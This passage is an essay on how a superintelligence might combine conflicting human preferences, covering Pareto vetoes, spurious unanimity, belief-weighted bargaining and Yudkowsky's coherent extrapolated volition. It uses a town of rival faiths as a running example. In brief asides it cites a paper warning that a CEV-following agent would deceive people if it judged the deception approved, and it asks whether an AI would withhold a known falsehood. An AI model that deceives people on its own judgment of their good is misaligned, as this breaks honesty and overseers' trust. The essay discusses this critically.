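Overruling the public in this way is hard to call democratic, but it can be sensible. OpenAI points out that participants judged individual answers and were not asked to consider wider effects, such as targeted political persuasion on a massive scale. A person reading one tailored political message may see nothing wrong with it. If a superintelligence acted only on people's combined ratings, no staff would be there to notice the danger. Its designers could add a review, but the reviewers would then have the final say over what everyone else wanted.

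## Acting only on what everyone accepts

Deciding by votes or sums can sacrifice some people for the benefit of others. A cautious designer might instead forbid the AI to do anything that leaves somebody worse off. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off by their own preferences and nobody worse off. An AI limited to Pareto improvements would in effect give every resident of the town a veto.

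### The veto in the town

The rule needs a starting point to improve on. Suppose life in the town without a superintelligence is worth 5 points to everyone except F, who rates it at 0. Tolerance under the AI is worth 9 or 10 to the other 99 residents and still 0 to F, so it is a Pareto improvement. Law A, law B and punishment each leave many residents far worse off. The AI therefore chooses tolerance without comparing one person's points with another's.

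David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, proposed a rule of this kind for settling disputes over what a superintelligence should do. If people can't agree, one of them is drawn at random to decide, but may choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. This is random dictatorship with a safeguard, since F couldn't hurt anyone even after winning the draw.

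The starting point matters here as much as the default does under a supermajority rule. If law A already governed the town, any member of A could veto tolerance. A superintelligence could probably produce enough wealth to pay the members of A to accept tolerance, but it would then be paying people to stop oppressing their neighbours, and a single member who refused every offer could keep law A in force.

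### When every action wrongs somebody

Cederborg thinks the rule fails for a more basic reason. He argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that in a large group of people, any choice a powerful AI makes, including doing nothing, will make things worse for someone.

Changing one of F's numbers shows why. Suppose F believes that an AI with the power to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and that living under an AI that neglects this duty is worse than having no AI. F now rates tolerance at −1 instead of 0, so tolerance is no longer a Pareto improvement. Punishment would satisfy F, but the other 99 residents would rather have no AI than be punished. That leaves no permitted option on the list. Even if the AI does nothing, F is worse off than with no AI, because the AI could punish heretics and doesn't.

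A hostile preference doesn't always block every option. One critic of Cederborg's argument imagined nine heretics, one fanatic and a machine that can make 20 cakes. They all like cake, but the fanatic dislikes each cake a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. If the machine gives each heretic one cake and the fanatic 11, the heretics each gain 1 point and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. Everyone is better off, although the fanatic gets more cake because of his hostility.

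Cederborg's fanatic can't be won over with cake, because he objects to an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world, and no gift would make the AI ethical. The critic doubted that this objection would survive reflection, since fanatics today already tolerate unpunished heretics and even trade with them. Someone who learned how the universe really works might also find the word "heretic" meaningless.

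Cederborg replied that the fanatic's view is built from common moral feelings. Many people think someone is a bad person if they witness a serious crime and could safely report it but don't, whatever good they do later. Many also think that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and that it matters in itself who is in charge. Learning more facts may not change these values.

The critic also suggested that the AI could get around the objection by creating a successor that is unable to punish anyone and so has no duty to, or by creating many AIs of human ability and leaving the future to them. Cederborg answered that the fanatic would see either move as another way of letting heretics escape.

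Another repair is to change the starting point from a world without a superintelligence to one with an idle superintelligence. Inaction then can't make anyone worse off, by definition. But Cederborg imagines a second fanatic, who regards a machine that never acts as a mere object and doesn't mind it. As soon as the AI acts without punishing heretics, he thinks an unethical ruler controls the world, so the AI would have to remain idle forever.

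Even if the starting situation were terrible, there might still be no improvement that everyone accepts. Cederborg imagines a world in which everyone feels as if they are on fire, and two people each want heretics to suffer. They define heresy so differently that every possible person is a heretic to at least one of them. Relieving anyone's pain, including their own, would make things worse for at least one of the two, so the AI could not do it.

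### How many fanatics it takes

The veto blocks every AI only if someone would prefer no AI to one that spares heretics, whatever other benefits it offers, and would still think so after whatever reflection the designers require. At least one heretic must also prefer no AI to being punished, which is plausible.

The first condition is demanding, but a large population makes it much more likely that someone meets it. Suppose one person in two billion does. If people's views are independent, a random group of 100 has about a 1 in 20 million chance of containing such a person. A world of eight billion would contain four on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e⁻⁴, or 2%. A rule that works well for a family or a company could therefore be almost certain to fail for humanity.

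But people's views after reflection may not be independent. If some fact or argument would change one careful fanatic's mind, it might change nearly all of their minds. The size of the population would then matter much less than whether such a fact or argument exists. The critic gave a 20% chance that beliefs like these would not survive reflection, but warned that this number was not very stable.

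The same critic later cited a survey in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell themselves, and conceded that wishes like this make an empty list very likely. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone can want an enemy to suffer and still accept 11 cakes to leave that enemy alone, and respondents can agree with a dramatic statement without facing any consequences.

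Economists often describe policies as Pareto improvements without running into this problem. According to Cederborg, this is because they silently ignore anyone who would object to a policy because it makes life better for heretics. This does little harm in a debate about taxes, where such people have no veto, but an AI that gave everyone a veto couldn't ignore them.

An AI that can do nothing is much safer than one that imposes law A, but it would be useless. It couldn't even stop a plague if one person thought the victims deserved it. Its designers would be under pressure to weaken the rule. They might require only 99% agreement, which would replace the veto with a supermajority vote, or ignore objections they consider unreasonable, which would let them decide whose wishes count.

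### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Even if the AI finds something that everybody wants, doing it might violate someone's rights, as in Sen's example of the prude and the libertine. The action might also be a terrible idea that people support for contradictory reasons.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing at −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 points and prefers to fight. But they can't both have an 85% chance. One will gain 1 point and the other will lose 5, so together they are certain to lose 4. If they agreed on the odds, at least one would back out.

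The French economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. His obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Wars of religion can fit this pattern, since each side may expect God to help it win.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives a more peaceful example. A poor country is considering building a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people hate their traditional way of life and support the bridge because they think it will end that way of life. The rest love the traditional way of life and support the bridge because they think it will add a little convenience and change nothing important. Everyone wants the bridge, but one group will get the opposite of what it hoped for.

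Mongin argues that a preference alone gives an outside decision-maker no reason to act. The decision-maker has to look at why people prefer what they do, and in these cases their reasons conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but unanimous support doesn't settle the question.

These cases are easy to produce. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people rank two outcomes in opposite ways and disagree about the probability of some event, there are infinitely many bets that both would want to make. An ordinary government would never think of most of them. A superintelligence searching for actions that everyone prefers could find a great many, and it would have no reason to prefer genuine agreement unless its designers had given it one.

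Following unanimous preferences also causes trouble for an AI that tries to be consistent. Expected utility theory requires the AI to have its own probabilities and utilities. Mongin reports a theorem that, under some technical conditions, such an AI can always follow unanimous preferences only if it copies either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces similar results, for people with less precise beliefs, to spurious unanimity.

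Gilboa and colleagues avoid the theorem by requiring the decision-maker to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that its utilities must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of everyone's probabilities. An AI that followed this rule with equal weights would put each duellist's chance of winning at 50%. It would expect each to lose 2 points on average, so it would not endorse the duel.

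Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Neither sees the other's ball. Someone who draws a white ball will assume that the other person probably drew a black one, which would make the number of white balls drawn odd. If both draw white, they will agree that the number is probably odd, although it is two.

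*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this complementary ignorance, a term from earlier work by Mongin and Marcus Pivato, and points out that the repair by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler doesn't prevent it. An AI could often fix it by telling each person what the other knows. Religious disagreements may be harder to fix this way, because each side often knows the other's evidence and rejects it.

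### Betting on a prophecy

An AI could also build people's conflicting beliefs into its own rules. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how a machine should act for two parties with different preferences and different beliefs about how the world works. He assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and that neither wants to change their mind any further. He looks for a Pareto optimal policy. A policy is a plan for what the machine will do after anything it might observe, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs.

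Let the parties be faiths A and B. For any policy, work out how much each faith expects to get from it, and plot the two numbers as a point on a graph. The AI can choose between policies at random, so the points for all its policies fill a shape without dents. The Pareto optimal policies lie on the upper-right edge of the shape. For each point there, we can find weights a and b, neither of them negative, such that the policy maximises:

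a × (what A expects) + b × (what B expects)

What A expects is an average over everything the AI might observe, weighted by A's probabilities. The same is true of B with B's probabilities. Once the AI has made some observation o, its next action can no longer affect the cases in which it would have observed something else. So it should choose the action that maximises:

a × P_A(o) × (what A expects after o) + b × P_B(o) × (what B expects after o)

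Here P_A(o) is the probability A gave to o beforehand, given what the AI had already done, and P_B(o) is the probability B gave. Critch's result is that after every new observation, each party's weight is multiplied by the probability that party had given to that observation. If both parties always gave the same probabilities, as Harsanyi's theorem assumes, the weights would keep their original ratio.

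*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If a robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet. But the bet always produces a total of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40.

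Now suppose that A's scripture says a sign will appear in the sky on a certain date. A gives this a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, and the two faiths start with equal weights. If no sign appears, A's weight is multiplied by 0.1 and B's by 0.9, so the weights are now 1 to 9. After three independent failures they are 1 to 729. (This assumes that A stays just as confident about each new date. If its confidence fell after each failure, it would lose weight more slowly.)

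To show how this affects the town, we can leave out the 10 residents who belong to neither faith and treat each faith as a single party. The AI waits for all three dates to pass and then chooses a permanent arrangement, using the utilities from the original table.

| Signs that appear | Weights, A to B | What the AI chooses | Probability according to A | Probability according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
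| 3 | 729 to 1 | Law A | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | Tolerance | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | Tolerance | 2.7% | 24.3% |
| 0 | 1 to 729 | Law B | 0.1% | 72.9% |

If no signs appear, tolerance scores 1 × 9 + 729 × 9 = 6,570 and law B scores 1 × (−50) + 729 × 10 = 7,240. The AI therefore puts the members of A under law B permanently. But they had welcomed the policy because, by their own probabilities, it was worth 0.729 × 10 + 0.27 × 9 − 0.001 × 50 = 9.67 points to each of them, compared with 9 for guaranteed tolerance. The members of B, whose probabilities were the reverse of A's, also calculated that the policy was worth 9.67 points to each of them.

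Believers who are completely certain do even worse. If A had given the sign a probability of 1, A's weight would fall to 0 after a single failure, and the AI would ignore the interests of A's members from then on. Beforehand, they would have accepted any treatment in that case, because they thought it couldn't happen. If every party had given what happened a probability of 0, all the weights would be 0, and Critch and Russell note that the AI could then do anything without violating the theorem.

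F could exploit this. Suppose the other 99 residents are certain that a particular comet will never appear, but F thinks there is a one in a million chance that it will. F proposes that the AI keep tolerance unless the comet appears, and punish everyone else if it does. The 99 believe they lose nothing, and F expects to gain slightly, so the proposal is a Pareto improvement on tolerance.

The result also favors vague faiths. A faith that makes the same predictions as everyone else about anything the AI can observe never loses weight, however strange its claims about the afterlife. Faiths that make bold, testable predictions and get them wrong do lose weight.

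### Whether consent justifies the outcome

The members of A understood the bet and wanted to make it. If the AI had refused, everyone in A and B would have felt denied something valuable. Critch also cares about such deals because two rival nations that can't agree on a policy for a shared AI may each build their own and cut corners on safety in the race. Letting each nation bet on its own view of the world could make sharing more attractive to both.

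On the other hand, people don't usually stake everything on a bet. A member of A who loses this bet loses more than the right to spread A's law, because their weight covers all their interests, including their wish to avoid pain and to practise their faith in private. Their children, who never agreed to the bet, will also live under law B.

The lower weight makes more sense for some wishes than for others. Critch observes that the AI behaves as if it were unsure which party is right about both facts and values, and were learning the answer from what it sees. He calls this interpretation a bit unnatural, but it suits religion better than most subjects. If A's prophecy fails, that is some evidence that A's scripture doesn't come from God, which is some reason to care less about enforcing A's law but no reason to care less about whether A's members suffer.

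It is also unclear whether the two faiths consented. Mongin distinguishes between what people prefer and what they decide. A unanimous decision can have democratic authority even if the voters had different reasons for it. An AI that reads people's minds and finds that they would all prefer a bet has learned about their preferences, but nobody has decided anything. Consent is a stronger defence if the two faiths negotiated and signed an agreement.

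People often regret agreements they accepted and try to get out of them. Critch and Russell say that contracts that include bets could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. In practice, a treaty between nations can only be so harsh, because the loser may tear it up. A superintelligence could enforce the bet even if the losers were desperate to cancel it.

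The AI may also have known all along that no sign would come. If it said so and the members of A believed it, they would no longer want the bet. If it kept quiet, it would let them gamble away their freedom on a mistake it could have corrected. If it told them and they didn't believe it, it would have to choose between respecting their judgement and protecting them from the consequences.

### The no-betting condition

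*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a way to reject such bets without deciding whose beliefs are right. Everyone affected must prefer the change, and there must be at least one belief that they could all hold and still prefer it.

In one of their examples, Ann bets Bill a dollar that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the probability is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so both expect to gain. The bet fails the test because there is no single probability at which both would expect to gain.

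Two people can both accept an investment even if they disagree about its chance of success. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success, but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks it has only a 30% chance. If he puts up the money in return for half the profit, he still expects to make 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would accept this deal at either person's probability, so it doesn't depend on one of them being wrong.

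The prophecy policy fails because no single belief about the signs would justify both groups in accepting it. Compared with tolerance, each member of A gains 1 point if all three signs appear and loses 59 if none do. Members of A should therefore accept the policy only if they think seeing all three signs is more than 59 times as likely as seeing none, and members of B should accept it only if they think seeing none is more than 59 times as likely as seeing all three. F's comet proposal also fails, because no belief about the comet could make the other 99 residents want to be punished if it came.

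An AI could apply this test without knowing what anyone believes, because it depends only on how much people value the outcomes. Gilboa and colleagues present it as a minimal change that rejects relatively few Pareto improvements. They allow the shared belief to be one that nobody holds, reasoning that if each person might be wrong, everyone might be wrong.

This makes the test too weak for some religious cases. Suppose a town contains only faiths A and B, and everyone in it wants the AI to end all life there painlessly. Members of each faith expect to go to heaven and expect members of the other to go to hell. Their reasons contradict each other, but they would all still want the AI to do this if they all believed that everybody goes to heaven. The plan therefore passes the test, and the AI kills the whole town.

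Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong use a stricter version, in which the shared belief must be a mixture of beliefs people hold. Under any mixture of the two faiths' beliefs, a better chance of heaven for one faith means a worse chance for the other. If hell is at least as bad as heaven is good, compared with ordinary life, the two faiths can't both be better off, so the AI leaves the town alone. But the stricter version wouldn't help if both faiths were wrong in the same way, for example if each was sure everyone would go to heaven.

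Neither version helps when a fanatic has already vetoed every option, because both can only remove options from the list of Pareto improvements, and that list is already empty.

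## Acting on what people would want if they knew more

The members of A who gambled their freedom on a prophecy got the deal they wanted, and it ruined them because the prophecy was false. An AI could try to avoid such results by acting on people's extrapolated preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew more, instead of their stated ones. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which a superintelligence would do what humanity's extrapolated preferences agree on (Yudkowsky, 2004). Haggstrom (2014), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, thought Bostrom seemed most inclined to endorse this approach.

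### From one person's wishes to everybody's

Yudkowsky illustrates extrapolated preferences with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would want box B if he knew.

In the 2004 paper, the AI predicts what people would want after four changes, which it makes to models of their minds and not to their actual brains. The modeled people know more, think faster, are more like the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together", which means that the AI also predicts how they would influence one another. Yudkowsky's later article on Arbital replaces the last two changes with better self-knowledge and self-control.

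Yudkowsky names three signs that an extrapolation may be unreliable. "Spread" means a person could end up wanting any of several things. "Muddle" means their wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if they had one but complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The AI then looks for strong agreement among many people. Opposition counts for more than support, and preventing something takes less agreement than steering everyone into one particular future. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where people don't agree, the AI leaves them alone. In Arbital's example, it would not choose people's pizza toppings, but it would stop a rogue machine from turning everyone into paperclips, because nearly everybody would want the machine stopped.

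This rule works well in the town even before anyone learns anything. Law A has 51 mild supporters and 48 strong opponents, so the AI doesn't impose it. Punishment has only one supporter. Nearly everyone likes tolerance, and nobody strongly opposes it.

But the paper gives no formula for how much strong opposition it takes to cancel weak support, and any formula would have to compare the strength of different people's preferences. A later version of CEV, in which delegates bargain over the result, is meant to fill this gap. CEV is supposed to begin by determining what system humanity would like to live under, and before he published, Yudkowsky began to worry that strict rules about agreement would make a bad first system too hard to replace. He decided that a sufficiently strong win might have to be able to rewrite the system completely. The AI's first decision might therefore remove the rule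 that protects the 48 opponents of law A.

### Religion and hatred in the 2004 paper

The paper discusses religion mainly through a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled and careful enough to build an obedient superintelligence. They fear that their own errors will spoil the future of Islam. To find advice that would protect them from errors they can't see, they ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. He would never agree to follow the Quran, so the best they can do is tell him not to trust his present opinions, and to work out what he and everyone else in the world would think if they knew more. Yudkowsky concludes that he should take this advice himself.

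The terrorists can accept the plan because they expect that everyone who knew enough would become a Muslim. Yudkowsky says he would not want them to find out in advance that everyone ends up an atheist, in case they were tempted to interfere.

Arbital compares this kind of agreement to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but accept the experimental method, and admits that it is easier to agree before the AI has produced an answer. The comparison fits the terrorists and Yudkowsky less well, since each side agrees because it is sure the answer will favor it. If the extrapolation works, better-informed versions of the losers will accept the result, but the actual losers, who have to live with it, may not.

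In another story, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that he is protecting other people. The AI examines his mind and finds that he hates Steve and invented the excuse. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded as he wishes, the murder would horrify him, so the AI doesn't count it as something he wants.

Yudkowsky also expects hatreds to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. The hatreds of faiths A and B would cancel out as long as each faith targeted the other. But if both wanted to punish the 9 residents without a religion, their hatreds would add up, and 90 people would agree on the punishment.

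Yudkowsky says an attempt at CEV would fail early and harmlessly if the AI predicted that people wouldn't want a machine with no immortal soul to predict their choices. Geoffrey Miller's religious readers, who would find such a machine sacrilegious, could block CEV this way, but only if enough of them still objected after extrapolation.

### Which disagreements knowledge removes

CEV is much more attractive if religious conflict is mostly a dispute about facts. Suppose A and B disagree about whether God dictated A's scripture. A member of A starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour, and a member of B with odds of 99 to 1 against. The AI shows both of them evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if humans wrote the book unaided. If they reason ideally, each divides their odds in favour by 1,000. The member of A now gives God's authorship a probability of about 9%, and the member of B about 0.001%,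 so they agree for practical purposes.

Evidence that is only 10 times more likely if God did not dictate the book still leaves the member of A 91% sure that he did. A believer who starts at 100% stays there whatever the evidence. The 2004 paper partly answers this by treating people as muddled if they refuse to consider that they might be wrong but would be indignant to discover that they were.

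The evidence humans have on religious questions doesn't seem very strong. *Religious Disagreement* points out that people as thoughtful and well-informed as we are reach very different religious views. A superintelligence would know more than any of them, and might be able to work out when people wrote a text or whether a miracle happened. But it might know no more than we do about a god who prefers to stay hidden. If so, its models of A and B would still disagree, and it would have to treat their disagreement like one about pizza toppings.

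Other disagreements are about values that rest on facts. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky lists ways a man called Bob could be wrong, by his own standards, to condemn abortion. Bob may have false beliefs about what fetuses are aware of, or be confused about consciousness. A Christian upbringing he no longer trusts may still influence him. Or he may think abortion is wrong because God forbids it in the Bible. Yudkowsky thinks enough knowledge would remove all these errors.

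Extrapolation has the best chance of resolving a conflict that rests on a factual mistake. If the members of A want everyone to live by their law only because they think God commands it, and they learn that he doesn't, they will no longer give law A an extra point over tolerance. But some may have come to love the law for its own sake. Knowledge can also add to a conflict. A tolerant member of B might learn that a neighbour's family had cheated his grandparents out of their land. If A's scripture turned out to be true and commanded the punishment of heretics, many people who had been tolerant out of doubt would have less reason to be tolerant.

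Some values don't rest on facts of this kind. A person may believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering deters nobody and does no other good. Loeb (1995) identifies an intuition behind theories of informed desire, that our motives would be better if we were fully informed. This is obviously right about Fred's boxes, but much less obviously right about someone who wants wrongdoers to suffer, because full information might help them find wrongdoers without changing what they want.

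Arguments and self-knowledge could still change such a person's mind, as they changed Fred's. But Fred already wished he hated less. Someone who is ashamed of pitying sinners and wishes to be sterner would become sterner under the same procedure. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* accepts that some psychopaths might refuse a pill that would make them care about others, however much they knew, and that some moral differences may be impossible to resolve.

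So extrapolation would probably make hostile preferences rarer without eliminating them. How much the remaining ones matter depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. A few fanatics can't create the broad agreement that CEV needs before it acts, but if everyone had a veto, a single fanatic could block everything.

A single person's values may also conflict in ways that knowing more can't fix. Haggstrom suggests that people would reject a future of constant artificial pleasure because it would leave them nothing to strive for. So they want something to be missing from their lives, but they would also prefer a future in which they had it. If the AI keeps supplying what is missing, it may arrive at the future they rejected. Haggstrom doesn't know how serious this problem is. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, avoids assuming that flourishing leads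 to one coherent end point.

Arbital replies that an AI should ignore the points on which people's wishes conflict. If they conflict on every point, the designers have probably chosen a silly method, because there must be some way to help a large group of people, such as feeding those who are starving.

### The order in which people hear the arguments

Two careful designers could give the same person the same arguments in a different order and get opposite results. Suppose a member of A is undecided about imposing law A, at 50 on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour), and each strong argument moves them halfway towards its conclusion. An argument in favour takes them to 75, and an argument against then brings them down to 37.5, so they end up against imposing the law. If they hear the argument against first, they go down to 25 and then up to 62.5, so they end up in favour.

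Order doesn't matter in ideal reasoning about facts, because multiplying the odds by the strength of each piece of evidence gives the same answer in any order. There is no accepted equivalent for values. Early arguments can also decide which later ones a person takes seriously. For example, someone whom a preacher has convinced that doubt is a temptation may dismiss a sceptic who might have persuaded them if they had met him first.

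Experiences raise a similar difficulty. Rosati (1995) explains that in "Ideal Advisor" theories, such as Peter Railton's, your informed self has to know what each of your possible lives would be like. But after living as a monk, you might be unable to judge a soldier's life fairly. The AI could erase your memory between lives, but it would then have to combine the judgments of many versions of you with different outlooks, so it would face an aggregation problem even for one person.

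The AI could try the arguments in many orders and see whether the results agree. Yudkowsky recommends a similar approach for other uncertain predictions, which is to work out the answer both ways and leave people's options open where the results differ. An AI that did this would not impose law A just because the arguments happened to come in an order that favored it. It would also do less if people's conclusions depended more on the order, and nobody knows how much they do.

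Yudkowsky worries less about the designers' own choices. He accepts that different reasonable definitions of CEV could lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind which one humanity reaches as long as it is a nice place to live. This is sensible if all the end points are nice, but in the town one of them could be law A.

### If most people are selfish

Even if extrapolation works perfectly, CEV could also fail because most people turn out to be callous. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of humanity is selfish even after extrapolation. They wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with a computer create innocent artificial people and torture them. The only voters who would lose anything are the 20% who care about fairness. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility".

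A reader asked Eliezer Yudkowsky why he didn't build some inalienable rights into the AI. He answered that the AI could only learn what those rights were by asking people, and that if he wrote down ten himself, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would soon produce a bill of rights anyway.

*Position* (2026), a paper about which values AI should follow, proposes that AI should be honest and lawful whatever idealised people would want. It points out that an agent following coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception.

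In a later article on Arbital, Yudkowsky considers a harder version of the problem of selfishness, in which 90% of people are "selfish bastards" who would happily own and hurt artificial people. They would enjoy this enough to outweigh the other 10%, even if the AI considered how strongly everyone felt. If everyone counted equally, each objector would have to care more than nine times as much as each owner to prevent it. The artificial people would have no say because they don't exist yet.

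The article proposes a check by the people who contributed to building the AI:

1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone on Earth. It then works out the CEV of the contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and lets it approve or reject the result. If it approves, the AI goes ahead.
2. If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes or welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV votes on this fallback version too.
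3. If it rejects the fallback, the AI shuts down safely and the designers think again.

The contributors can't edit either result. They must judge whether each one is too horrible to allow, without considering whether they would prefer the next stage. When the AI works out what everyone else would want if they knew more, it leaves out any worry that the contributors might reject the result, so this worry doesn't change what people ask for.

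### Whether the check is fair

Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice, since people who think it is acceptable to use power without regard for others can hardly complain when the contributors leave them out. It defends the shutdown by arguing that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

The check limits what contributors can gain, because they can only choose between three outcomes and can't design a better future for themselves. But the billions of people who had no chance to contribute get no vote, and a wealthy donor's wishes could count for more than those of everyone who did a little unpaid work. Leaving people out also punishes them for what they would do with power they never had. If the AI left out most of what 90% of humanity wanted, the other 10% would decide almost everything, including how to treat the majority.

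The poetic justice is less convincing for religious believers. Someone who would use unlimited power to convert the world may want to do so out of love, to save people from hell. Such a believer cares about others' welfare but would override their wishes. The article doesn't clearly say whether the AI should leave out the believer's desire to convert others.

### Whether the check works

The check can only help if the contributors are better than everyone else. If 90% of people are selfish and the AI has 11 randomly chosen contributors with equal weight, the chance that most of the contributors are unselfish is about 1 in 3,400. Real contributors aren't a random sample, but Arbital assumes, without showing, that they object to slavery. People who help build a superintelligence might be unusually idealistic, or unusually keen on power.

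The fallback may also let in the people it is meant to exclude. A future slave owner could respect the wishes of every human being and still see artificial people as property. If "others" means only humans, he passes the test and the slavery goes ahead. If it includes artificial people, the designers have already decided the moral question they wanted CEV to answer.

The contributors' CEV is not an independent check on the method either. If the AI extrapolates people badly, perhaps by presenting arguments in a misleading order, it will extrapolate the contributors badly too, and the extrapolated contributors may approve the result for the same bad reasons.

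A living human would be more independent. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good future might horrify the judge, who could then reject it out of prejudice. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

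The shutdown is the most dependable part of the plan, if the AI obeys it. But it leaves the world without a superintelligence, and a less careful project might build the next one. The designers would also be tempted to keep adjusting CEV until a version passed. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts. After a dozen, according to Arbital, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose flaws were all hidden.

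### Who gets a say

CEV extrapolates what all living humans would want, including small children and members of uncontacted tribes, because leaving out powerless people would be, in Arbital's word, "jerkish". It doesn't include the dead, future generations or animals, but extrapolated humanity can give them a say if it thinks they should have one.

The article gives three reasons for leaving animals out of the extrapolation. We might be wrong about their moral importance, and including them would make that mistake hard to undo. An extrapolated animal might want something bizarre, such as to rule over other suffering animals. And people who don't care about animals might think it unfair to count animals' preferences from the start. Animals could still be protected. Once a superintelligence could provide everything else, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small minority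 who strongly objected could prevent it.

Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that this is inadequate. He asks us to imagine a CEV that extrapolated only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Everyone else's interests would count only as far as the men or the executive cared about them. Perhaps they would care a great deal after enough reflection, but few of us would take the risk. CEV puts animals and artificial minds in the same position. They are probably in more danger than the excluded humans would be, since people already cause animals enormous suffering in factory farms for the sake of taste.

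Moret fears suffering on an astronomical scale. People might spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations full of minds that can suffer, and copying a digital mind may take few resources. He would therefore have the AI work out what every being that can feel would want if it knew more, and include new beings as soon as they exist. He warns against counting the beings that will exist after the AI acts, because the AI could then create huge numbers of minds that are easy to please and satisfy them instead of us.

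His proposal would help with the selfish majority, because the artificial people would get a say as soon as their owners created them. But if they were few and the AI gave everyone an equal vote, the owners could still outvote them. A majority could also create new minds that shared its views. Moret expects extrapolated people to know better than to hand control to masses of worthless minds, but the members of A might be glad to create a million more believers.

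Moret has a stronger argument than Arbital, which claims that including animals would be unfair to people who don't care about them. Young children can't protest their exclusion any more than chimpanzees can, yet CEV includes them. A reader commenting on the article makes the related point that not everyone would accept equal votes for living humans, since some could argue for weighting votes by present influence, or for including the dead or future generations. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, which could provoke the conflict that equal votes are meant to avoid.

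Moret isn't sure anyone should try to carry out his plan. An AI that valued digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. If powerful people strongly preferred ordinary CEV, campaigning to give animals a vote could also cause a backlash that left animals worse off.

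## Bargaining among everyone's delegates

Parliamentary CEV, which Cederborg calls PCEV, uses negotiation to decide how to weigh people's extrapolated preferences against one another. The AI models a delegate for every living person, and the delegates bargain and then vote on what the AI should do. Philosophers developed its rules for a different problem.

### A parliament inside one person

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed the parliament for a person who can't decide which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates trade support across issues and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who thinks egoism is 90% likely to be right and utilitarianism 10% would mostly live for themselves. But they might donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian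 delegates would give up almost everything else to get that.

Bostrom added an "extra trick" in which the delegates believe that a lottery will settle the vote, so that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. In reality, the option with the most votes always wins, and the delegates never find out.

The trick is meant to fix the main fault of majority rule. A bloc with 51% of the votes would have no reason to offer anyone anything if it knew it was certain to win, but if it thinks it has a 49% chance of losing, it has good reason to seek a compromise, even with small groups. Because no lottery is actually held, there is no risk of drawing an option that nearly everyone hates.

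In 2016, Arbital applied the parliament model to humanity, with delegates representing people instead of moral theories. In its example, a small group of vegans could use most of their influence to protect animals while everyone else used theirs for other things.

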